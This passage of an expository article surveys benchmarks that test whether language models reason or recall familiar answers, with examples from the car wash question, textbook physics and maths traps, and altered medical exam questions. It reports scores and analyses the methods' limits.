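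An answer that depends on such a balance can easily change. Wunderlich's test used a different wording and let the models give a reason, and in it GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of ten attempts.

A sloping curve does not by itself show that a model is recalling an answer instead of reasoning. Someone who knows the car has to be there might still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, and GPT-OSS-120B's car wash score stays below zero at every distance. The case that it is recalling an answer rests on how closely its curve follows the one for coffee. Li and colleagues also tried a petrol station and a tyre shop, and with the tyre shop the same model did favour walking at the shortest distances. This is weak evidence, because the car in the tyre shop question has a flat tyre. Driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and Li and colleagues use it elsewhere as an example of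 a plan that can't work.

The scores also capture only a first inclination, since the models had to answer before writing any reasoning. But written answers sometimes show the same reliance on distance. In one of Opper's informal polls, the car wash was 8,500 metres away, and one model recommended driving because the walk would take several hours. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would favour walking to a car wash 50 metres away.

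### Taking the requirement away

A model can answer "drive" because it took into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe recommendation when someone is choosing between walking and driving. Changing the errand can distinguish these models. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that took the car into account should answer "walk", while one that always recommends driving will still answer "drive".

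The paired riddle tests checked whether a model drops the familiar answer when a new fact rules it out. The car wash test also checks whether the model returns to that answer once nothing rules it out.

Li and colleagues score such pairs by *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

In the car wash example, *p*A is how often the model answers "drive" when the requirement is active, and *p*R is how often it answers "drive" after a change to one fact removes the requirement. A model that always answers correctly has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 0, so *S* = 1.

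A model that always says "drive" gets every ordinary car wash question right, so *p*A = 1. But it also says "drive" when the errand is to buy the gift card, so *p*R = 1 and *S* = 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always says "walk" gets *S* = 0 − 0 = 0. Both score zero because their answers don't depend on whether the car is needed. But a test with only ordinary car wash questions would give the first model full marks and the second none.

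To measure selectivity more broadly, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices, each in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, the first version involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the second replaces the couch with a lamp. Five of 22 trained annotators judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the two best actions were opposite. In pairs that aren't about transport, *p*A and *p*R count whichever option the requirement calls for.

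Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026 by choosing between two options. A simple program recorded the choices, which avoided the errors of an AI grader that applied the requirement even where it no longer held. The last column of the table covers the 16 scenarios most like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination.

| Model | *p*A | *p*R | *S* | *p*A when an object must be there |
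| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
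| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

(Some values of *S* differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, so on the usual kind of test, with no second version, it would score 100 per cent and come first. But it also acted as if there were a requirement in 18 per cent of its answers to the versions without one, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which puts it fourth. These errors were consistent rather than random, since in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually picked the same cautious option in both versions.

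All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so the ordinary test overstates their accuracy. Accuracy over both versions is the average of *p*A and 1 − *p*R, which is lower than *p*A by half the difference between the two error rates, *p*R and 1 − *p*A. GPT-5.4 over-applied requirements 31 per cent of the time and missed them 8 per cent of the time. Half of that difference is about 11 points, so its accuracy falls from 92 per cent on the ordinary version to about 80 per cent on both versions.

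A right answer can thus come from a default as easily as from reasoning, and Opus 4.6's default looks sensible. Walking to have the car washed is useless, whereas driving to buy a gift card only wastes some fuel. A cautious adviser might reasonably lean towards driving, but *S* penalizes this as heavily as advice that leads to a useless trip. The raters could say that both actions were fine, and in the CORE-100 scenarios they nearly always preferred one, but that doesn't mean the other would make the errand fail. *S* is therefore a better measure of whether an answer depends on the requirement than of how good the advice is.

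### Where models still miss the requirement

Models over-applied requirements at similar rates in all five groups of scenarios, between 19 and 28 per cent, but they missed requirements mostly in the group that includes the car wash. In that group they chose the right option 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to nearly 100 per cent when the obstacle was, for example, a closed shop or a service the shop did not offer. In a scenario about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average.

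Li and colleagues had found the same weakness in a larger, less carefully controlled set of 500 questions. Fourteen models averaged 61.5 per cent when something had to be at the destination and at least 81.7 per cent on every other kind of requirement. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70 per cent with the most tempting wording (a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door) to 84 per cent with the least tempting (one about two miles away). This is consistent with the distance scores, where the requirement has to outweigh the influence of the short distance.

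Models most often miss a requirement that the question doesn't mention. When Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the requirement without giving the answer, Llama 4 Scout's *p*A rose from 0.80 to 0.97. An irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the colour of the couch, left it at 0.81. Models already near 1.00 had little room to improve. When the requirement is stated, the model still has to connect it to its choice, but no longer has to think of the requirement itself.

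CORE-100 has limits that affect how its scores should be used. The human score of 0.87 is too high to be a fair standard, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios, and scenarios that divided the raters were left out. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it. The models also could not ask where the car was or give a conditional answer, as they could in a real conversation. Claude, an AI model, drafted the scenarios, and the raters found the wording only moderately natural.

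Li and colleagues also confine their claims to behaviour. *S* shows whether a model's choices reliably follow the requirement (a high score means they do), but not how the model makes them. A model with a high *S* might have learned one habit for couches and another for lamps. The test is still a stricter way to judge proposed remedies, and several prompts that appear to help on the usual questions did little to raise *S*.

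### Newer models and a famous question

Later versions of the chatbots have done better on the car wash question, but not consistently. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), chorrocks reported 51 new runs of the question, with the car wash 100 feet away, in the chat apps that ordinary subscribers use. Of these runs, 21 failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking mode off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in a mode that adjusts the amount of thinking to the question. Grok 4.3 failed in a similar automatic mode after thinking for two seconds, but passed in its fast and expert modes.

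Models could still fail with thinking turned on. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed with and without it. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it again treated the question as a riddle but kept the correct answer, "drive". The report attributes the change to a model update, but each test was a single run, so chance could explain it just as well.

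Opper's polls record one answer per model, and they show how much chance can affect the results. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive", with the explanation that walking would leave the car behind, while GPT-5.5 chose "walk" to save fuel. GPT-5.5 chose "walk" again in another poll, where Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were right. But in a third, GPT-5.5 chose "drive" because the car had to be there, and Claude Opus 4.7 at first chose "walk". A correct vote could also come with a poor reason. In one poll, a model recommended driving partly because it avoids having to "walk with a potentially wet car". None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

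Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of a related kind in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Each of its 1,145 items is a request for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol pump, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the items until a strong model failed them.

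Models can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went ahead with 86.2 per cent of the tasks it recognised as impossible. Similarly, in Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the car wash anyway, but then chose "walk".

The question was well known by the time of these later tests, so correct answers are harder to interpret. Fame cannot easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in February, because four days was hardly long enough for companies to train their models on the question. But it may explain some later passes. Claude did well in May, but chorrocks points out that people have tried the question on Claude more than on any other model, and that Anthropic may have trained newer versions on it. In another of Opper's polls, one model's explanation for its vote to take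 the car included the fact that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test.

A model that has learned the answer to the car wash question can recall "drive" just as older models recalled "mother". The car wash question is then the familiar problem, and the errand to buy a gift card is the changed version. Li and colleagues similarly say that paired scoring partly corrects for the question's fame, since a model that merely associates car washes with driving will get the second version wrong. A wrong answer to the original question is still informative, perhaps more so now that the right one is widely available online. A right answer is much weaker evidence of reasoning unless the same model also tells the user to walk when the errand doesn't require the car.

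## Textbook calculations where the usual method no longer applies

A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so a model that returns exactly the wrong answer the familiar method gives almost certainly used that method. A wrong answer to the car wash question reveals little about how the model reached it, because there are only two answers to choose from.

### School and competition mathematics in 2025

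In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired simple puzzles and homework problems in Chinese with slightly changed versions. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with pictures. In one pair, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart at the same time, one at 60 kilometres an hour and the other at 70. In the original problem they drive towards each other and meet after 300 ÷ (60 + 70) hours, or about 2.3. In the changed problem they drive away from each other and never meet, so 2.3 hours is the answer a model would give if it recalled the original solution.

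Scores on the changed text problems were 52 points lower on average. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1 to 29.9 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.5 to 22.7 per cent.

A model might reasonably take such a change for a typing error. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the changed problems to only 41.0 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's to only 26.3 per cent, so mistaking the changes for typing errors explains at most a small part of the drop. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent, and models asked whether a game was fair disputed the meaning of "fairness" instead of answering.

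The models did worst on 32 text problems with no solution, such as finding the direction of the smoke from an electric locomotive. No model got more than 15 per cent of these right. Homework problems usually have solutions, so a model trained on them may learn to answer as if every problem has one.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of new numbers and of needing a new method. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Both versions stay close to the original text but have a new answer. The old method still solves the simple version but fails on the hard one. The model o1-mini solved 94.3 per cent of the originals, 95.0 per cent of the simple versions and 78.5 per cent of the hard ones. All 18 models did worse on the hard versions.

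In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so the probability falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed both conditions but concluded only that the three must sit together, and answered 1/12.

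The hard versions also need more difficult mathematics, so recall does not explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers closely and estimated that memorised methods or expectations caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because they rest on so few answers.

Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence by showing models the original problem and its solution just before the hard version. The large commercial models then corrected 24 to 40 per cent of their earlier errors, but they also failed problems they had solved without the example. The number of these new errors was 18 to 40 per cent of the number of earlier errors. Some of the new errors may be due to chance, but they suggest that a familiar solution can mislead a model that would otherwise have found the right one.

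These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models solve nearly all ordinary problems of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* in January 2026 with 96.4 per cent, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so high. GPT-5 still lost accuracy on *RIDE* (2025), a test that rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder, but the extra difficulty alone could cause that.

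### Traps in atmospheric science

Atmospheric science provides better evidence on newer models. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 436 problems from 13 textbooks and required models to answer each with a short program. A computer runs the program and accepts results within 5 per cent of the right answer. The computer does the arithmetic, and the program shows which method the model chose. GPT-5.5 in thinking mode scored 97.6 per cent on this test, called AtmosCoder-Bench.

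A multiple-choice test would hide many errors. On 480 sound problems from another benchmark, models scored 12 to 27 points higher when they chose among four options than when they had to compute the answer, even after correcting for lucky guesses. Models often reached the same wrong number in both formats, but when given options they picked the nearest one.

Ran and colleagues turned 67 of the problems into traps to test whether models check that a method applies. They altered one condition in each so that the textbook method would give a wrong answer, and calculated both that answer and the right one. They kept a trap only if the two answers differed by much more than the permitted error, the text supplied everything needed, and a strong model could solve it. The differences ranged from 13 to 880 per cent.

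A model counts as falling for the trap only if every number in its reply is within 2 per cent of the shortcut answer. Some candidate traps were based on wrong values that several models had already given, so their shortcut answers are less of a prediction.

Nine configurations, each a model with thinking mode on or off, attempted every trap three times. Failing a trap means little if the model cannot solve the original problem either, so the last column of the table counts a trap only if the same configuration had solved the original.

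| Configuration | Originals solved | Traps solved | Traps failed, where it solved the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 98.0% | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 97.0% | 96.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, thinking | 90.5% | 87.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, thinking | 88.1% | 82.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.6% | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1% | 73.1% | 21% |
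| Qwen-3.5-9B, thinking | 85.1% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7% | 57.2% | 36% |

The failure rate falls from 36 per cent to 3 per cent as the models get stronger. GPT-5.5 in thinking mode had the 3 per cent rate, failing on about two of 66 traps. Thinking mode lowered the rate in all four models that Ran and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made three of four older models worse in the puzzle study by Jang and colleagues.

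The low failure rates are probably underestimates, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and a trap that defeated every strong model could not enter the set. The high rates include some ordinary inconsistency. With thinking off, repeated runs of Qwen-3.5-9B on the same unaltered problems disagreed 36 per cent of the time, so the model would sometimes fail an original problem it had just solved. Replies that match the shortcut answer are therefore better evidence of recall than the failure rates are.

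### Two balls that should just miss

The hardest traps are problems that fall outside the range in which an approximation works. The nine configurations solved these 42 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 87 per cent for the other five kinds. However, the 42 per cent is based on few problems, because the configurations solved about 80 per cent of all traps, and that would not be possible if more than about eleven were of the hardest kind.

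In the clearest example, two balls 4 centimetres wide lie on a frictionless surface at 43° north, with their centres 8 centimetres apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds. Because the Earth rotates, each ball drifts to its right, and a slower ball has more time to drift. The task is to find the speed at which the balls just miss each other.

Let *d* be the width of a ball, *S* the distance between the centres and *v* the speed of each ball. The strength of the drift depends on *f*, which is about 9.95 × 10⁻⁵ per second at this latitude.

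The usual method assumes that the balls pass each other at the midpoint. Each ball gets there after a time *t* = *S*/2*v*. Its sideways acceleration is *fv*, so it drifts by ½*fvt*² = *fS*²/8*v*. The balls drift in opposite directions, which puts their centres *fS*²/4*v* apart. They just miss if this distance equals *d*, so

*v* = *fS*²/4*d* = 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second.

This works well for balls that start far apart. Here, though, they could touch after each has moved only 2 centimetres, halfway to the midpoint. The exact calculation follows the curved paths and finds the closest distance between the centres:

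closest distance = √(*S*² + (2*v*/*f*)²) − 2*v*/*f*

Setting this equal to *d* gives

*v* = *f*(*S*² − *d*²)/4*d* = 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second.

At this speed, 2*v*/*f* is 6 centimetres, so the closest distance is √(8² + 6²) − 6 = 4 centimetres, exactly the width of a ball. At the speed from the usual method, which is a third too high, 2*v*/*f* is 8 centimetres and the closest distance is only 3.3 centimetres, so the balls collide. If the balls started 25 ball-widths apart, the usual method's speed would be less than 0.2 per cent too high.

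Only 5 of the 27 attempts were right. Eighteen, from seven of the nine configurations, gave the shortcut answer, and the models' working explicitly assumed that the centres reach the midpoint. The same models could solve the original problem. If the exact calculation had been too hard, they would probably have made a variety of mistakes, but 18 of the 22 wrong answers were the same. A majority vote would have selected that wrong answer.

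The exact calculation is longer than the usual one, so difficulty might still have encouraged the approximation. Difficulty can't explain the errors in a trap about wind, where the arithmetic is the same as in the original problem. The air gets warmer towards the east, by 5 degrees every 100 kilometres, and the task is to find how fast a wind of 20 metres per second changes the temperature. The original problem has an "east wind", which blows from the east and brings warmer air, while the trap has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings cooler air. The temperature in the trap therefore falls by 0.001 degrees per second instead of rising at that rate. Of the 27 attempts, 19 were right and the other 8 all gave the original problem's answer.

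Sometimes a model's program contains a fact that should have led it to use a different method. In one trap, GPT-5.5 labelled a heat value as the average over a layer of air, then put it into a formula that needs the value at the ground, which is twice the average. In another, about winds at 80° north, DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote that the latitude and the Earth's radius were "not needed" and calculated as if the Earth were flat. Lines of longitude converge so sharply at that latitude that the Earth's curvature changes the answer completely.

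### Naming one method and using another

Nearly every configuration failed one of the benchmark's ordinary problems, which was not a trap, and only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded. A factory called Dogpatch Skunk Works releases a smelly gas from a 10-metre stack on a "totally overcast night", and the task is to find how far downwind people can smell it. The answer depends on coefficients that describe how quickly the plume spreads, and the problem specifies a set known as the Pasquill-Gifford or Turner coefficients.

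Strong models, including GPT-5.5 in thinking mode, used Briggs's formulas but labelled them as Turner's. Ran and colleagues examined 23 replies that used the Briggs formulas and found the coefficients attributed to Turner in 21 of them, so a reader who checked only the name of the method would miss the error. Most of these replies gave a distance of about 0.47 kilometres, while the answer key gives 0.54.

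The wrong distance is weaker evidence than the wrong name, because Turner's coefficients are curves on a chart, and the several published formulas that approximate them give somewhat different results. Ran and colleagues therefore exclude the task from their statistics on the hardest problems. But the formulas in the replies plainly don't match the names given to them.

DeepSeek-V4-pro made a mistake closer to the recall errors in the traps. It classified the air as stable because it was night, and overlooked the full cloud cover. Treating night air as stable is reasonable under a clear sky, since the ground loses heat and cools the air above it. Thick cloud prevents much of this cooling, so the standard scheme classifies a fully overcast night as neutral.

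The format of the reply can also affect whether a model uses what it knows. One problem is to find how high a layer of air must rise before fog forms. A quick method divides the gap between the air's temperature and its dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses) by 9.8, because rising air cools by 9.8 degrees per kilometre. But the dew point also falls, by about 2 degrees per kilometre, so the gap shrinks by only about 8 degrees per kilometre. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 got this right in all three attempts when it had to write a program, but when it had to answer in prose, it used the quick method all three times and gave 0.61 kilometres instead of 0.76. Capable models had similar overall scores in the two formats, so writing a program is not an advantage in general.

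### When only the numbers or the wording change

The same benchmark provides strong evidence against the broader claim that models merely repeat textbook answers. Ran and colleagues wrote five versions with new numbers for each of 346 problems, and five reworded versions for each of the 436. They compared how 16 configurations performed on the originals and the new versions.

Neither new numbers nor new wording caused a statistically significant change after correction for the number of comparisons. With new numbers, the largest fall was 2.9 points and the largest rise 2.6; with new wording, they were 1.8 and 3.7. The test could have missed an advantage of less than about two points on the familiar versions, but not a drop as large as those on RoR-Bench.

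Ran and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers to the versions with new numbers repeated the original answers. Only 173 of 10,430 (1.7 per cent) did. In one problem, however, twelve of the sixteen configurations gave the original answer of 680.5 when the right answer had become 741.3.

Other tests show that small changes to numbers or wording can still affect models' answers. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), new names or phrasings that kept the meaning changed three open models' answers on 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of school mathematics problems. The models were unreliable, but recall hardly explains these errors, because the original answer was still right and a model that simply recalled it would have passed.

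*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell by up to 51.55 per cent when only the numbers changed. But new numbers can make arithmetic harder, whereas on AtmosCoder-Bench a computer does the arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that models coped fairly well when the vocabulary of competition problems changed, but open models did much worse when the text itself was distorted.

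### Documents with altered facts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of remembered facts. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. A model can use the same steps to answer questions about the original and fictitious versions, but it must read the invented facts from the text. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people checked and corrected it.

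All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On questions that required reasoning and had a new answer, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, lost 7.8 points. Tighidet and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of effort, and more thinking did not remove the difference.

Only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the real one, so the models' errors rarely came from ignoring the document and recalling the real facts. The models still clearly did better on real documents than on fictitious ones, possibly because remembered facts help a model understand a real document. Invented names may also make the fictitious text harder to follow.

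The design probably keeps the number of repeated facts low, because a document that doesn't mention Apollo or its astronauts gives a model little reason to recall the date of the moon landing. Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and figures. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as the document became entirely fictitious. Mixing real names with false facts was therefore harder for models than complete fiction, which suggests that the remaining names led them to recall conflicting facts. The low rates of repeated facts were measured on fully fictitious documents, so they don't show how often this conflict leads a model to give the remembered answer.

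### What separates the two results

The changes differ in whether the old answer and the old method still work, and in how much of the familiar setting remains.

| What changed | Old answer | Old method | Familiar setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Right | Works | Remains | No measurable drop on AtmosCoder-Bench |
| Numbers | Wrong | Works | Remains | No measurable drop on AtmosCoder-Bench |
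| Names, numbers and dates throughout | Wrong | Works | Mostly gone | Drop of 6.5 to 8.1 points, few old answers |
| One decisive condition | Wrong | Fails | Remains | 3 to 36% of traps failed, many with the shortcut answer |

In textbook calculations, models mostly recall methods rather than answers. A recalled method still gives the right result when only the numbers change, as long as they stay within its range, but it gives a wrong result when a changed condition makes the method inapplicable. When Yan and colleagues built RoR-Bench, they ruled out changes to the numbers alone, on the grounds that models handle those well. The scores of o1-mini on MATH-Perturb fit this explanation, since it did as well as on the original problems when the old method still worked and 16 points worse when it did not.

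A benchmark that changes only the numbers in a problem is a good test for memorised answers, but it cannot detect when a model uses a method where it doesn't apply.

How openly the problem signals the change also seems to matter. The configurations solved 86 and 87 per cent of the traps about definitions and averages, such as the heat trap, where the text describes the value as a layer average. The ball problem does not state that the approximation fails, so a model has to compare 4 centimetres with 8 and realise what follows. Models had similar trouble with the unstated requirement in the car wash question. However, the different kinds of trap also involve different physics, so a fair test would have to vary how openly the same problem states the decisive condition.

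## Medical questions with the expected answer taken away

A model can injure a patient by applying a familiar method that doesn't fit the case. High marks in medical examinations are limited reassurance because, as Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, the most widely used medical benchmarks mix questions that need several steps of reasoning with questions a model can answer from remembered facts.

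In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish reasoning from recall by removing the answer a model might remember. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and those 68 became the test. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco had described this replacement technique earlier in 2025.

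In one of these questions, the original answer was "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needs no treatment. A model that reaches this conclusion won't find it among the options and has to reject everything else on the list.

All six models did worse on the altered questions, although the prompt encouraged them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent, o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4 and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9 to 42.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence or give the altered questions to doctors.

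### Is the new option just harder?

I think Bedi and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. When the right answer is listed, a solver only has to find it more convincing than the others, but if it is missing, the solver has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong.

Suppose a solver gets 90 per cent of the original questions right and, when the right option is missing, has a 10 per cent chance of accepting each of the three wrong ones. If these mistakes are independent, it will reject all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 per cent of the time. Its score falls by 17 points, about as much as o3-mini's, even though it never recalls an answer. The larger drops of the other models would need a higher rate of mistakes or some further cause.

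Models may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in examinations, which would be a habit about examinations rather than medicine.

The clinician's check is the study's main safeguard. It matters because examination questions often ask for the best next step, and the second-best step may be acceptable once the best one is gone. But only one clinician checked each question. Replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and leaving the right one in place would have been a useful control. If scores had fallen there too, the wording of the option would have partly caused the drop.

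The test also has no shortcut answer, unlike the atmospheric science traps. "Reassurance" is still the right advice, but a model can't choose it, so its wrong answers don't show whether it was looking for an answer it remembered. The study is good evidence that exam scores depend on question format, but much weaker evidence that models recall answers.

### Questions written to defeat the habitual response

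Kim, Podlasek and colleagues built a more direct test, mARC-QA, in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. Some give a laboratory result just past the usual threshold for treatment but describe a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply. Just over half of the 100 questions include seeking more information as an option.

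In one question, a patient who takes a blood thinner and was born without a brain (anencephaly, in the question's wording) has become less alert. The shortcut answer is to order a head scan, because doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain when patients on blood thinners become less alert. Such bleeding is impossible in this patient, so the right choice is to seek more information, such as how long the patient has been drowsy. GPT-4o got the question wrong because it took an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity as a sign of possible bleeding, although an abnormal recording would be expected in a patient without a brain.

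Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading and an amputated limb. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to take it again, and o1 recommended doing so on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist. Like the claim that three days without food would kill the lions, the cuff is an invention that makes the familiar answer possible.

Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50, and o1 with 48. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because a question was included only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) similarly reports that models failed four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge.

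Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question 15 times and checking how often the answers agreed. They then scored the models with the *Brier score*, the average of

(*c* − *o*)²

where *c* is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times has *c* = 1 and gets the worst possible score of 1 for that question. If only 9 of the 15 runs agree on the wrong answer, *c* is 0.6 and the score is 0.36.

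Even the best models repeated their answers far more often than they answered correctly, and the smaller models were even more overconfident. However, the method may exaggerate the models' confidence. The researchers varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days, and where possible switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words. Under these conditions, a model that slightly prefers one answer may give it every time.

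A more basic worry is that some of the answers in the key are wrong. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians gave the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 consistently got nine of those 20 right and eight wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that the questions are sound, because flawed ones should have produced inconsistent answers. That holds for vague questions, but if the key were wrong, a competent model would disagree with it every time. The eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed therefore most need checking. Kim and colleagues reread them and found no systematic flaw.

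### What newer models do

Much of the same team repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 per cent. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66 per cent. With only five physicians, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

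GPT-5.1 no longer tried to recheck the blood pressure and instead treated the patient according to their condition. Calibration also generally improved, though some overconfidence remained, especially in the smaller models. The questions are public, so newer models may have learned some of them, but the improvement is also consistent with stronger models failing less often on the atmospheric science traps.

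mARC-QA has no original version of each question to compare with the changed one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built a paired test of 5,383 cases covering 49 diseases. Each original describes a patient in the first person. In the changed version, an AI model replaced the symptoms that decide between two similar diseases, so that the second disease became the right diagnosis, and left the rest of the story alone. The original diagnosis is then the shortcut answer.

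The last three columns below cover only the pairs whose original the model diagnosed correctly. They show what it did with the changed version.

| Model | Originals solved | Gave the new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave some other diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
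| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in about half of these pairs. In over 35 per cent of the errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, it ignored the deciding symptom. In the others, it acknowledged the symptom but still got the diagnosis wrong.

I doubt that recall fully explains these high rates. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, which is why even GPT-5 solved little more than half of the originals. In a case that close, the details common to both versions may slightly favour the first disease, so a model that weighs all the details could choose that disease both times. The table includes only the pairs in which the model chose it the first time.

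The changed cases may also have been checked too leniently. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 served as judges, and a pair entered the test only if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis. When the same models took the test, they gave that diagnosis in less than a third of the pairs in which they had got the first case right. They may recognise a correct diagnosis that they can't produce themselves, or they may accept suggested diagnoses too readily. Four physicians approved 96 per cent of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but they too were assessing a proposed diagnosis. Chen and colleagues give no scores for physicians who diagnosed the cases themselves.

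None of these medical tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Better than doctors on hard cases

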